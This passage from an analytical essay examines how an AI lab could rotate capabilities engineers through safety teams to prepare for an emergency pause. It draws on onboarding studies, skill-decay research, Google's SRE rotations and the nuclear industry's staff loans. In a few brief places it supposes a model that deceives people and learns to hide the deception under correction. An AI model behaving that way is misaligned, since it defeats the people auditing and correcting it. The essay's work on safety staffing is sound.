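All these studies compare large teams with small ones, rather than following a team that grows sixfold in a week, and open-source volunteers are not much like a lab's employees. Still, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes research finding that small GitHub projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from the rest. A safety team might likewise keep its central research with experienced staff and give newcomers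 separate pieces to build.

### How long engineers take to settle in

For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), Ju, Sajnani and colleagues interviewed 15 managers at Microsoft and 32 developers who had recently joined a new team, about a third of them from elsewhere in the company. One manager expected a newcomer to learn the tools and source code in the first week, to design something sensible after three or four months, and to work independently after six. Another expected a newcomer to take three to nine months to become an expert in one part of the system. *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), also based on interviews, suggests that a team should expect to support a newcomer for around three months.

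The closest match to Ruth's situation is a survey of 374 Microsoft engineers who had changed teams within the company. Hilton and Begel's *The Organizational Dynamics of Software Engineers* reports that the engineers' own estimates of how long they took to settle in ranged from no time to five or six months. Engineers who had chosen to move took longer than those who had no choice. Volunteers often wanted a new challenge, so they may have moved to less familiar work. An emergency redeployment would also move people to unfamiliar work, so the shorter times for engineers who had no choice may not apply to it.

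Being a good engineer does not seem to make new staff useful much sooner. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied eight Microsoft product groups and surveyed 411 recent hires for *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*. By some measures, senior engineers took slightly longer than beginners to match their new colleagues' output. The new hires said it helped to have a mentor and to already know the tools and processes. They also reached a normal number of code changes before a normal number of files changed, which takes a broader understanding of the system. A redeployed engineer could therefore look productive some time before she was ready to work alone.

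DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, a newsletter summary of Google's research, reports that new engineers at Google named three main obstacles: learning a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and finding the person who knows the answer. It also reports that engineers took three to six weeks longer to ramp up when the pandemic forced them to start remotely. A rotation would help staff learn the technology and find the right people. Better documentation would help every newcomer and wouldn't require a rotation.

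Some preparation takes even less time. *EngThrive* (2026) describes an experiment in an organisation of about 4,000 developers, whose managers gave some new hires a trivial first code change. Those hires made their first change 30% sooner and made 23% more changes than the control group over their first year. Interviews suggested that the trivial task had got them to set up their software and learn how the team worked. A lab could ask every engineer with a pause role to make a trivial change to the safety team's code, which might take an afternoon. An AI tool that automated much of the setup cut the time to a first change by 65%, so AI help may narrow the gap between trained and untrained staff.

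Suppose a newcomer's output rises steadily from nothing to normal, so that over the ramp-up she loses half that period's normal work. If training shortened the ramp-up from three months to one, she would gain a month of work. She would then do two thirds more work in a three-month pause (two and a half months' work instead of one and a half), but only about 3% more in a three-year pause.

### An illustrative example: 300 newcomers and a team of 60

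Suppose a lab pauses and sends 300 capabilities engineers to a safety team of 60, and each newcomer needs 20% of a mentor's time for three months. The newcomers would need 60 full-time mentors, which is the whole team, so the team's own research would stop for those three months.

Now suppose that 150 of the engineers have rotated through the team before and each need only 5% of a mentor's time. They take up the equivalent of 7.5 full-time mentors and the other 150 take up 30. That total of 37.5 leaves the equivalent of 22.5 people to carry on with research.

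The 20% assumption is reasonable. A modelling exercise in McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development* assumes that each newcomer needs a quarter of an experienced person's time, though only for 20 days. At that rate, the 300 newcomers would need 75 mentors, which is more than the team has, but for about a month instead of three.

The 5% is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If the rotated engineers needed 10%, the team would have 15 people's time left. If they needed as much help as everyone else, the lab would have gained nothing from rotating them.

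The load on experienced staff could also be higher in a crisis. Of the six developers in Ju and colleagues' interviews who had joined a team under pressure, four had to start with whatever was most urgent instead of working up from simple tasks. One of the four said she had no confidence at all. Another enjoyed it, because everyone was too busy to mind his questions. Managers made such starts easier by pairing the newcomer with an experienced developer, which takes up even more of that developer's time.

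Newcomers produce some work while they learn, so the lab would not stop completely even if all 60 researchers were mentoring. But nobody would have time to choose the questions or check the answers, which are the jobs an untrained engineer is least able to take over.

The lab could instead stagger the arrivals, sending three waves of 100 untrained engineers three months apart. Each wave would need 20 mentors, leaving 40 researchers to continue their work. Over nine months, the team would do the same amount of research as if it had stopped for three months and then worked at full strength for six. Its work would never stop, which matters if the danger is urgent, but the last wave would reach normal output six months later than if everyone had arrived at once. In a three-month pause, the second and third waves would never arrive.

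Staggering works better when some of the engineers have already rotated, because they can go first. They need only 7.5 mentors, which leaves 52.5 people's time for research. Three months later they can help teach the others. The 150 untrained engineers need 30 mentors, but 210 people can now share the mentoring, so the original team has to supply fewer than nine of them. Rastogi and colleagues' survey gives this plan some support, since new hires said they got the most help from colleagues who had recently ramped up themselves.

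| Arrangement | Mentors needed | Original team's time left for research |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 at once, none rotated | 60 | None |
| All 300 at once, 150 rotated | 37.5 | 22.5 people |
| Three waves of 100, none rotated | 20 at a time, for nine months | 40 people |
| 150 rotated engineers first, the other 150 three months later | 7.5, then 30 shared among 210 people | 52.5 people, then about 51 |

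If the pause lasts only three months, the last arrangement is effectively the same as leaving the untrained engineers where they are. That may be the right choice for work that only the safety team can teach. Those engineers could meanwhile keep servers running or build tools. The example also leaves out the work that capabilities teams lost while the 150 were away.

Even the staggered plans are very fast by the standards of Brooks's time. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, cited in Brooks's *Notes and References*, estimated that a large project can grow by 30% a year before the strain damages its informal structure. A team of 60 could therefore add 18 people in the first year. The rule of thumb is old, but even a loose version strengthens the case for permanent transfers.

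### How quickly the training fades

The 5% also depends on the rotated engineers remembering what they learned. Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. The best-known meta-analysis of it, published by Arthur and colleagues in 1998, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles in which researchers had tested people after training and again after a period without practice.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss of skill in people who went less than a day without practice. After a year or more, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. Arthur and colleagues also found a larger average loss on cognitive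 tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). The larger loss is the more relevant one for safety teams, whose work is almost entirely cognitive.

A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2013), whose results Tatel also reports, found a milder loss of 0.71 standard deviations after three to six months. It included only training relevant to organisations. Wang and colleagues too found that people retained cognitive tasks less well. But people retained a task better when it had many steps or when its conditions kept changing, and most safety research has both features.

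Neither study provides much evidence about an engineer who rotated two years ago. About half of Arthur and colleagues' data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. Wang and colleagues had none beyond six months. Many of the tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, were also far simpler than research.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, has much better data on long gaps. It pools 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gain in speed after 13 months. The study covers only skills that involve physical movement, so the numbers may not apply to reading transcripts or designing experiments. If the pattern holds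 there, a returning engineer could work at nearly her old pace while making more mistakes, and her colleagues might not notice at first.

Medical evidence shows that some skills fade faster than others. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, emergency airway skills decline within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept 76% of their improvement in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year.

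Relearning is also quicker than learning. In one early experiment that Tatel describes, a psychologist practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. People in these experiments usually could not match their old performance at once, but they recovered it in less time than they had taken to acquire it. Ruth might therefore forget much of what she had learned and still be ahead of a colleague who had never been on the team.

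### What dates and what lasts

These experiments measure forgetting, because the researchers gave people the same task both times. At a frontier lab, the task also changes. Ruth may remember exactly how to start an experiment in the alignment team's software but find that the team has replaced the software.

Knowledge of commands, codebases and file locations probably goes out of date fastest, followed by knowledge of methods. In 2025, teams of Anthropic researchers did most of the work of auditing a faulty model themselves, and by 2026 *AuditBench* was testing AI agents on the same kind of task. An engineer who had learnt only the earlier procedure would have a lot to relearn. She would still know why an auditor needs to include some harmless models, and why a finding from a model's internals means little if a plain text search would have produced it. Problems and standards of evidence like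 these change more slowly than tools do, though no study cited here measures how long engineers retain them.

Staff should also remember the people they worked with, and getting to know colleagues takes a long time. *Large Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (2023) covers more than 10,000 people who joined Microsoft in early 2022. After six months, they still had noticeably weaker networks of contacts than established staff. Ruth already has contacts at her lab, so she would start ahead of them, but few of her contacts may work on safety. The benefit is still uncertain, because when Rastogi and colleagues asked new hires whether already knowing the team had shortened their ramp-up, the answers differed between product groups.

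People also leave. In his notes, Brooks quotes F. J. Corbató of MIT, who said to expect turnover of 20% a year on a long project. At that rate, about a third of the colleagues Ruth met would be gone after two years.

### How often to refresh the training

Regular practice can prevent much of the decay. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, two groups learned to suture with surgical instruments. The group that kept practising at home took a median of 218 seconds at the end of training and 189 seconds six months later. The group that stopped slowed from 196 seconds to 309.

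The estimates for physical skills suggest a refresher about every six months, before people lose half their gain in accuracy. If an engineer's skill fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, it would drop by roughly half a standard deviation between six-monthly refreshers and nearly a full one between annual ones. Cognitive skills seem to fade faster, so six months is probably closer to the longest safe interval than to a safe average.

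Ruth would need to practise with the tools more often, but each session can be short. Once a quarter, she could run a small experiment in the alignment team's current software, which would also show whether her permissions still worked. Every six months, she could spend a few days on a live project and practise interpreting results, because losing accuracy there would do the most harm. Experienced engineers at Google preferred learning from real tasks to tutorials, so a live project is likely to suit her better than repeating a course.

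A lab could soon replace the studies of surgeons with its own data. It could give returning engineers a new blind audit before each refresher and measure how far their results had fallen.

Without refreshers, the earlier example would leave less time for research. If the 150 engineers had rotated at an even pace over the previous two years, only about 38 would have finished within the last six months. If the other roughly 112 now needed 10% of a mentor's time instead of 5%, the newcomers would take up the time of about 43 mentors, leaving 17 people's time for research instead of 22.5.

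### If nobody can predict the crisis

A LessWrong commenter's doubt about detailed plans for a pause also applies to training. A lab might train 150 engineers to audit models for hidden aims and then have to pause because someone is stealing its models, which would make most of the specialised training useless.

Spreading people across teams reduces both the risk and the benefit. If the lab divided the 150 engineers equally among alignment, interpretability, evaluation and safeguards, and the crisis concerned only one of those, about 38 would know the right team. If each of the others needed 10% of a mentor's time because they knew only a neighbouring team, 17 people's time would be left for research, as in the example without refreshers. If the lab had also neglected refreshers, only about nine of the 150 would have been on the right team within the past six months.

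In almost any crisis that concerns a model's behaviour, the engineers would need access to the safety teams' systems, some practice in reading records of what a model did, and the habit of looking for a simpler explanation. Rastogi and colleagues' survey gives some support for teaching these basics, because new hires in most of the product groups said that already knowing the processes shortened their ramp-up. Cross-training and short refreshers can provide all of this without a full rotation for everyone.

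Evaluation is probably the safest choice for longer rotations. A lab that has paused because its model is dangerous has to show that the danger is under control before it resumes, whether the danger is deception or help with biological weapons. It will need people who can build the tests and explain the failures, and many of the tests can run in parallel. The main exception is a pause over stolen models, which needs security engineers, and none of these rotations would train them.

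## What have rotation programmes in other fields shown?

For years, engineers at Google and at US nuclear plants have been able to join a reliability or safety organisation for a fixed period and then return to their old jobs. Participants speak well of the experience, but there is much less evidence that these rotations made anything safer. NASA and the US military are useful mainly as examples of how organisations treat the careers of staff who go on rotation.

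### Google's Mission Control

Google's site reliability engineers (SREs) are programmers who keep services such as search running instead of adding features to them. Developers who build the features may never deal with the failures, so Google created Mission Control, a programme in which a developer spends six months on an SRE team. According to *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2016), the programme aims to increase the number of engineers who understand the challenges of running a highly reliable service at Google's scale.

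Jennifer Mace, a site reliability engineer (SRE) at Google, describes its rotation programme in Container Solutions' *Jennifer Mace on How Google Does SRE*. Any developer can join with a manager's permission, and afterwards either returns to the old team or takes a permanent job in reliability. Google does not force anyone to become an SRE, and SREs can transfer to development at any time, according to *How Does Google do Planet-Scale Engineering for a Planet-Scale Infrastructure?*, High Scalability's summary of a 2016 talk by a Google director. Development groups also fund SRE support from their own staffing budgets, so a group whose software is hard to run can employ fewer developers.

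Google's site reliability engineers (SREs) are supposed to spend at least half their time on engineering projects, so a visiting developer keeps writing code, which gives their career some protection. Developers from other companies often fear that being on call will leave them little time for anything else. Google therefore monitors how many incidents each person handles in a shift, and some teams in Seattle hand over on-call duty to colleagues in London at night.

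Paul Newson joined one of those teams in May 2016. He had previously explained Google's cloud products to outside developers and, before that, worked as a software engineer on its storage service. Newson (2017), in *Adventures in SRE-land*, describes how the team prepared him. He had a week of general training, followed by weekly lessons from colleagues and project work. In weekly sessions called "Wheel of Misfortune", he practised solving typical on-call problems. He shadowed the engineers on call and then became their backup, dealing with the less urgent problems alone. He became the first person to respond to an alert only after that.

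Four problems reached Newson in his first shifts, and one was serious enough to need a coordinated response. He took charge of the response while an engineer from the development team led the search for the cause and a more experienced SRE advised him on his decisions. They traced the fault to a recent change and reversed it. Newson later said in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *SRE II with Paul Newson* that he never fixed the problem himself, and that his job was to make sure people who could fix it were working on it. A redeployed capabilities engineer might likewise be useful as a coordinator before she could do safety research, if she knew whom to call.

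It took him months to get that far. About two months into the rotation, he said on the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *Site Reliability Engineering with Paul Newson* that he did not yet understand how Google responds to incidents and hoped to go on call the following quarter. The rotation lasted eight months instead of six, and he still had projects to finish. If he had stayed for only three months, as Ruth would in the hypothetical rotation, he would probably have left before taking charge of anything urgent. A lab could give rotating staff responsibility sooner in some areas, because a mistake in a practice audit does not cut off any customers.

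About half the developers who take part in Mission Control stay in SRE. This is good evidence that they liked the work, although they volunteered for it and many were presumably curious already. It is also a success for Google, which finds SREs hard to hire. If a lab rotated 20 engineers and the same share stayed, it would gain ten permanent safety staff and ten people it could call back in an emergency. However, the managers who lost the ten who stayed might be less willing to approve further rotations.

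Mace believes that the developers who go back help their teams build in reliability from the earliest stages of a new feature. A lab would want a similar benefit even if no emergency ever came. But Mace's claim is an impression, and the share of developers who stay is not evidence about the products of those who go back. Google could test the claim by comparing outages in products whose developers had and had not taken part, though volunteers might have been more careful developers to begin with.

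### A drill for everyone else

Google has at least ten times as many engineers outside SRE as in it, and some of them also go on call. Six-month rotations could not reach them all, and even the one-week orientation for new SREs is expensive. *Get Your Non-SREs Oncall Ready!* (van Winkel and Lipinski, 2024) describes a much shorter alternative.

During the orientation, trainers deliberately break a simple photo service, and groups of three students repair it. For the short version, the trainers worked out the correct repair for each fault and listed the skills a student needed to make it. They cut everything else from the three and a half hours of preparatory classes and recorded what remained as a video. A student runs each session in place of a teacher, using notes on the solution and a recording of an SRE working through it.

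Positive ratings of the drill exceeded negative ratings by 95 percentage points. The trainers also report a "similar time to mitigation" where they could measure it, presumably compared with new SREs who had taken the full orientation. The second result is more useful, because it suggests that students could skip most of the preparation without taking longer to make the repair. But the trainers had built the video around the faults that students would meet, so we can't infer that the same students would do well in a real outage with a different cause.

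A lab could easily copy the method by planting a fault in one of its evaluations, such as a tool that fails without an error message, and giving Ruth an afternoon to find out why the model scored so badly. She would practise telling a weak model from a broken test, and the lab could measure how long she took to find the fault.

Petoff, van Winkel and colleagues (2019), in *Training Site Reliability Engineers*, also think that developers can benefit from much less training than an SRE needs. They warn that even full SREs lose familiarity with a service and with troubleshooting if they are on call too rarely. Google trains new SREs in groups drawn from different teams, and members often use the group's mailing list to ask each other for help long afterwards. If a lab rotated people in groups, Ruth would keep a few contacts on every safety team, including those she had never joined.

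### Loans to the nuclear industry's own inspectors

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The institute evaluates plants, oversees their training, analyses what goes wrong at them and helps them improve. The companies that run the plants accepted this because a failure by any one affects all the others, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

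INPO borrows many of its staff from the industry it inspects. In 2007 it had about 300 permanent employees and about 60 on loan. The loans typically lasted 18 to 24 months, and the borrowed employees made up about a third of the technical staff. The numbers have hardly changed since, as Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, reports. (Whether people can fairly judge an organisation that they will soon rejoin is a separate problem, and it applies to labs too.)

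Unlike emergency training, these loans are meant to bring INPO people with recent experience of running a plant. In return, the visitors receive training and see how others work. A plant operator on loan already knows what a well-run control room looks like. Ruth would arrive on the alignment team without the equivalent knowledge and would need more help. Even with visitors who need less help, INPO has about two permanent technical employees for each one. At that ratio, a safety team of 60 could take 30 visitors at a time, compared with the 300 who arrived at once in the earlier example.

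Member companies fund most of INPO's budget, which was $81.6 million in 2007, through dues based on how many plant sites and reactors they have. INPO also expects them to participate fully in the loan programme. If a company does not respond to INPO's programmes, INPO can raise the matter with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend its membership, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. This pressure gives plant managers a reason to lend staff, though not necessarily their best staff.

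Some of the people loaned to INPO are very senior. Ho Nieh, a vice president at the utility Southern Nuclear, went on loan in June 2024, and President Trump nominated him to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in July 2025, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. A few permanent INPO employees go on loan the other way, mainly for their own professional development. Jeff Place, who now leads INPO's work with the industry, once ran nuclear operations at the utility Xcel Energy on such a loan. Neither man's career seems to have suffered, but their cases are poor evidence of what happens to an ordinary engineer who comes back after two years.

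Far more people make short visits than go on long loans. In 2006 the industry sent INPO more than 600 employees for short assignments, mostly on teams that evaluated plants or their training. They brought an outside view and took home ideas from other plants. If 60 people are on loan at any time for 18 to 24 months each, only 30 to 40 finish a loan each year. INPO had 27 member companies in 2007, so on average each would have got back one or two people a year from long loans and sent more than 20 on short visits.

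### Did the loans make reactors safer?

US nuclear reactors became safer and more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical plant generated 63% of the electricity it would have at constant full power, and a fault triggered an automatic shutdown about six times a year. By 2007, the median plant generated more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Total radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

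INPO attributes this to the industry's commitment to go beyond what regulations require, with the institute's support. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* also presents the change as a success for self-regulation. Place gives most of the credit to the companies' own staff. All three may be right, but none isolates the effect of the loans. During the same period, the industry also introduced evaluations, accredited training and shared reports of failures, and the federal regulator carried out its own inspections.

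There is no obvious comparison group either, because INPO has, since its founding, included every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States. A better test would compare companies that lent many people with companies that lent few, or a plant's record before and after its engineers came back. Even this could mislead, since a well-run company may find it easier to spare good staff.

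The industry's record is therefore reasonable evidence that an organisation with borrowed staff can be part of a successful safety system. It is weak evidence that borrowing staff caused the success, and it provides almost no evidence about readiness for an emergency.

### Careers at NASA and in the US military

NASA created its Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) in 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The centre independently tests and analyses NASA's high-risk projects and has a representative at each of the agency's field centres. Engineers from elsewhere in the agency can join on rotation.

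One job advertisement suggests how NASA protects engineers on rotation. The post, a senior engineering job at the Johnson Space Center, was open only to the centre's own employees and to NASA staff on long-term rotation to the NESC or a related safety centre. A lab could easily do something similar by letting engineers on rotation apply for every new post in the departments they had left.

In NASA (2023), a former NESC chief engineer credits the organisation with helping to transform the agency's safety culture and encouraging people to speak openly. The engineer saw this at first hand, but as a senior member of the organisation being praised. The praise is also for the NESC as a whole, so it does not show what engineers on rotation did differently after returning to their usual jobs.

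The US military goes further and ties promotion to work outside an officer's own service. Officers belong to separate services, such as the Army and the Navy, and a joint-duty post is in an organisation that works across them. Ambitious officers used to have good reason to avoid these posts, because people in their own service decided on their promotion. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 generally requires officers to complete a joint-duty assignment before becoming a general or an admiral. Congress also expected the services to promote officers in joint posts at rates comparable with those of colleagues who stayed in their own service, so that a service could not just send the officers it valued least.

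A lab could copy both rules by requiring people to serve on a safety team before they lead a large capabilities team, and by publishing promotion rates for staff who had done so and staff who had not. This would reach people who would never volunteer for something like Mission Control. The lab would most need to prepare these people, because it could not wait for volunteers in an emergency. But the rules might also fill safety teams with temporary staff who only wanted the credential.

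The law allows exceptions, including one for officers promoted mainly for their scientific or technical qualifications. A lab would face pressure to similarly exempt the engineers who keep its largest training runs going, although they would be among the staff with the least to do if training stopped.

The number of generals who have held a joint post shows that the services obey the law, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the law works. To find out whether those generals are better at running joint operations, somebody would have to compare their performance, for example in exercises.

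### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear industry has agreed standards for running a plant well. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations writes performance objectives with the industry's help, and its evaluators check how well each plant meets them. A newcomer can learn the objectives and then apply them under supervision. Google sets a target for each service, such as answering 99.99% of requests successfully, so an engineer can see whether a repair has worked. If a recent change caused a failure, she can often reverse the change before she understands the failure.

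Alignment researchers have no comparable list of conditions that a safe model must meet. If a new model turns out to deceive people, a lab can go back to the previous one, which removes the immediate danger but doesn't fix the new model. If researchers then try to correct the new model, they have no direct way to measure whether the deception has gone, and the model may only have learnt to hide it better.

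Reliability work is less routine than this contrast suggests. Newson explained that Google's SREs try never to have the same failure twice, by fixing the cause or automating the repair, so each alert should be new to the person who receives it. Since they can't rehearse a failure that has never happened, SREs practise skills that help in any incident, such as forming and testing explanations, deciding when to call for help, and keeping everyone informed. Petoff and colleagues teach that troubleshooting is a series of failures, and that a wrong explanation is still useful if it rules something out. An evaluator investigating why a model failed a test works in much the same way.

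The comparison is therefore strongest for evaluation and safeguards, where a lab can stage a problem, watch an engineer deal with it and check the result. It is weakest for open-ended interpretability and alignment research, where an experienced researcher can show Ruth how to run an experiment but may not know which experiment is worth running.

### What a lab could still copy

Google's method of gradually giving visitors more responsibility should work in most safety teams. Ruth could first watch a colleague audit a model, then read the same transcripts independently and compare conclusions, and finally lead an audit with the colleague as her backup. If a real emergency came halfway through her rotation, the team would know how much to trust her with. The method would work less well for choosing research questions, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

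Three months looks short for a rotation meant to produce someone who can work alone. Mission Control officially lasts six months, and INPO's loans last at least 18. This doesn't prove that the extra time is necessary, and INPO keeps people longer partly because it needs their labour. But Newson's experience suggests that a lab should first decide what the engineer must be able to do by the end of the rotation, then set its length accordingly. Three months might be plenty for narrow engineering tasks.

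Both Google and the nuclear industry give many people brief experience and a small group much more. A lab could do the same, with an afternoon-long drill for every capabilities engineer and long rotations for those who would lead groups of newcomers in an emergency. Because unused skills fade, it also helps that the drills are easy to repeat.

The nuclear industry also has outsiders check its training. Gallier describes a board that decides every six years whether to renew the accreditation of each company's training programmes. Three of the five members on each panel must come from outside the nuclear utilities. A lab could similarly ask outside safety researchers to review its course. They could not certify that the course would prepare people for every danger, but they might notice that it taught outdated tools or that nobody ever failed.

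Measuring readiness is harder for a lab than for a power company because there have been few AI disasters to count. INPO has a similar problem because serious accidents are rare, so it also counts smaller events that could lead to them. It aims to halve these events between 2020 and 2030, and Place says the industry has beaten its target every year so far. A lab could count faults that its evaluators caught late, or measure how long they took to explain a suspicious result. It would have to watch for people reporting fewer problems to look good.

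A lab could test the rotation itself with a simple experiment. If 40 engineers volunteered for 20 places, it could choose 20 by lottery and ask the rest to wait a year. Both groups would take the same staged audit before the second group started its rotation, and a second audit six months later. Since all 40 had volunteered, enthusiasm alone could not explain a difference between the groups, and the second audit would show how much of that difference had lasted.

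## How many people should rotate, and what would it cost in output?

A lab that sends an engineer to a safety team loses her normal work while she is away. It loses a little more when she returns, because her own team's code has changed and she has to catch up. The basic cost is:

share of capacity lost = (time away + time to readjust) ÷ interval between rotations

The interval runs from the start of one rotation to the start of the next. Readjustment is measured by the work time lost, so a month at half speed counts as half a month.

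### The cost for 500 engineers

Suppose a lab has 500 capabilities engineers, and each spends three months of every three years on a safety team. Three months out of 36 is 8.3%, so about 42 engineers are away at any time. If each loses another half month after returning, the lab loses 9.7% of its capabilities engineering time, or the work of about 49 engineers.

The half month is a guess, and it is short because Ruth would be returning to software she knows. If she lost two months, the cost would be 13.9%.

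| Arrangement | Capacity lost | Equivalent in engineers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 rotate for three months every three years, with no readjustment | 8.3% | 42 |
| The same, with half a month to readjust | 9.7% | 49 |
| Only 50 rotate, on the same terms | 1.0% | 5 |
| Only 50 rotate, but for six months | 1.8% | 9 |
| All 500 take a two-week course every year | 3.8% | 19 |
| All 500 do an afternoon drill every year | 0.2% | 1 |

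The output lost depends more on how many people rotate than on how long each one stays. A lab would lose less than half as much output from giving 50 engineers six months each, the length Google uses in Mission Control, as from an annual two-week course for everyone.

Three years is a long time between rotations, given how fast skills fade. If all 500 engineers rotated at an even pace, only about 83 would have finished within the last six months. To keep everyone that fresh by rotation alone, each engineer would have to leave again six months after coming back, which would reduce capacity by 39%. Refreshers take far less time. Three days every six months and an afternoon each quarter come to eight working days a year, or about 3% of an engineer's time. If 50 engineers took them, the lab would lose another 0.3% of its capacity.

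### What the formula leaves out

Rotation would also take up the safety team's time. If each visitor needs 20% of a mentor's time, hosting 42 visitors at a time would take the equivalent of about eight full-time members of a 60-person team, whereas a programme for 50 engineers would take less than one.

The formula also gives every absence the same weight. If a training run fails while Ruth is away, and nobody else understands her part of the software, thousands of chips may sit idle while her colleagues work out what went wrong. If she is away a month later, between runs, they might hardly notice her absence. A lab can reduce the disruption by choosing the dates carefully and having a colleague learn her system first, although this takes up the colleague's time.

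Some engineers won't return to capabilities work. About half the developers in Mission Control stay in reliability work. If the same share of the 50 stayed on safety teams, the capabilities teams would lose about eight people a year, or 1.7% of their staff, though the safety teams would gain those people. This 1.7% is more than the total output loss in the formula, and the losses would accumulate unless the lab hired replacements.

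The visitors also do useful work. If Ruth ramps up steadily, as assumed earlier, and takes three months to do so, she does 1.5 months of safety work during her stay. Her mentor loses about 0.6 months, so the safety team gains 0.9 months of work. If the lab values safety work as highly as capabilities work, the net loss falls from 3.5 months to 2.6, and the output lost by rotating everyone falls from 9.7% to 7.2%.

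### Flexible factories

A lab can save a lot by not teaching every engineer the work of every safety team. The classic argument for limited flexibility comes from car manufacturing. Jordan and Graves (1991), in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, considered how many different models each plant should be able to build. Carmakers have to decide this one to three years before production starts, and their sales forecasts over that period had missed by about 40% on average. (The journal version of the work appeared in 1995.)

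Suppose two plants can each build 100 cars, and demand for each of two models is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. If each plant builds only one model, and customers want 50 of one and 150 of the other, one plant is half idle while the other is 50 cars short. If each plant could build both models, together they would meet all the demand. Across all combinations of demand, this flexibility raises average sales from 167 cars to 178.

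Jordan and Graves then simulated ten plants and ten models. Plants that each built one model sold 853 cars on average, and plants that could all build every model sold 954. The plants needed very little flexibility to get most of this gain. In the best simple arrangement, each plant could build one extra model. Plant 2 could also build plant 1's model, plant 3 could build plant 2's, and so on round to plant 1, which could build plant 10's. Plants in this ring sold 950 cars, with ten extra assignments instead of 90.

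The ring works because spare capacity at one plant can help a plant further along. If model 1 sells badly and model 6 sells well, each plant between them takes over some of its neighbour's work until there is room for more of model 6. When the plants formed five separate pairs with the same number of assignments, they sold only 896 cars. Neighbours in the ring can also be fairly similar. One plant might build trucks and vans, and the next vans and cars, so no plant has to build both trucks and cars.

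Safety teams could handle ordinary changes in workload by cross-training some staff in a ring. If some evaluators could work on safeguards, some safeguards engineers on alignment, some alignment researchers on interpretability and some interpretability researchers on evaluation, any team with a busy month could draw on spare time in all the others. Nobody would have to learn more than one new job.

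### Why an emergency is different

The factory result depends on demand rising for some products while it falls for others. Jordan and Graves found that flexibility is worth less when demands rise and fall together. It is worth nothing when every plant already has more orders than it can fill. In an emergency, all the safety teams may be short of people, and moving an evaluator to interpretability would ease one team's shortage by worsening another's.

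A pause frees many people, all of them in capabilities. A lab might have ten equal teams in a ring, five in capabilities and five in safety, with each team trained in the work of the team before it. A pause stops the capabilities work and doubles the safety work to be done. If the five capabilities teams are next to each other, only one of them has learnt any safety work, so only a fifth of the freed staff can help. If capabilities and safety teams alternate, all five capabilities teams can help. The alternating ring has the same number of teams, but the lab has to train its entire capabilities staff in safety.

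Labs can therefore learn from factories what to teach each engineer, but not how many engineers to teach. Ruth can learn evaluation, which is close to her own job, and leave interpretability to a pretraining researcher. But a lab that wants to move 200 trained engineers in the same week has to train all 200 beforehand.

### How many to train

How many people should rotate depends on how many the lab expects to move to safety. Suppose the safety team of 60 in the earlier example wants to keep half its time for research, which leaves the time of 30 people for mentoring. If an untrained newcomer takes 20% of a mentor's time and one who has rotated takes 5%, then S arrivals, of whom T have rotated, need 0.2(S − T) + 0.05T mentors. Setting this equal to 30 gives T = (0.2S − 30) ÷ 0.15.

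| Engineers who move in the emergency | Number who must have rotated | Cost to a lab with 500 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | None |
| 200 | 67 | 1.3% |
| 300 | 200 | 3.9% |
| 400 | 333 | 6.5% |

The team could absorb 150 people with no rotation, although they would start slowly. Beyond that, each additional person in the surge would require more than one rotated engineer, because even rotated engineers need some help. Moving more than half of these 500 people, as a LessWrong commenter wanted a lab to do with its capabilities researchers, would require at least 133 of them to have rotated, which would reduce output by 2.6%. Rotating 50 people would raise the number the team could absorb from 150 to only about 187.

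An annual two-week course for everyone would reduce output by almost the same amount as rotating 200 engineers. To be equally useful when 300 people arrive, the course would have to halve the mentoring each of them needs, from 20% to 10%. Its one advantage would be that the lab could choose any 300 of its staff.

Whether it is worth rotating 200 engineers depends on how likely an emergency pause is. With refreshers, the rotations would take up the work of about 26 people every year. If training saves each engineer a month of ramp-up, as assumed earlier, the 200 engineers would gain about 17 years of work in a pause, and their mentors would save about seven and a half. One pause would therefore return about 24 years of work, slightly less than the programme uses in a single year. If the chance of a pause were 10% a year, a month of safety work during the pause would have to be worth about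 ten times as much as an ordinary month of engineering for the programme to break even.

People who expect a catastrophe might easily accept that ratio, and the safety work done during rotations would lower it somewhat. But the calculation favours a small programme, or preparation that takes little staff time, such as drills and pause roles, unless the lab thinks an emergency is likely and close.

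### Does variety make people better at their own jobs?

The calculations so far assume that Ruth returns as good at her old job as when she left. She might be better, because she has learnt something useful, or worse, because she has had less time to deepen her expertise.

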